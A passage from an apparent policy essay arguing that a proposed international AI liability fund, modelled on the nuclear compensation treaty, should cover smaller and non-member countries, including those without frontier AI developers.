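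Smaller countries would need protection before that happened. A fund that helped only its members, as the nuclear one does, would leave out patients whose governments had never heard of the treaty or couldn't meet its conditions. The nuclear amendment offers a partial solution, since countries without reactors could join without paying. An AI fund could do the same for countries without frontier developers, and could also pay for urgent repairs in countries that had not yet joined.
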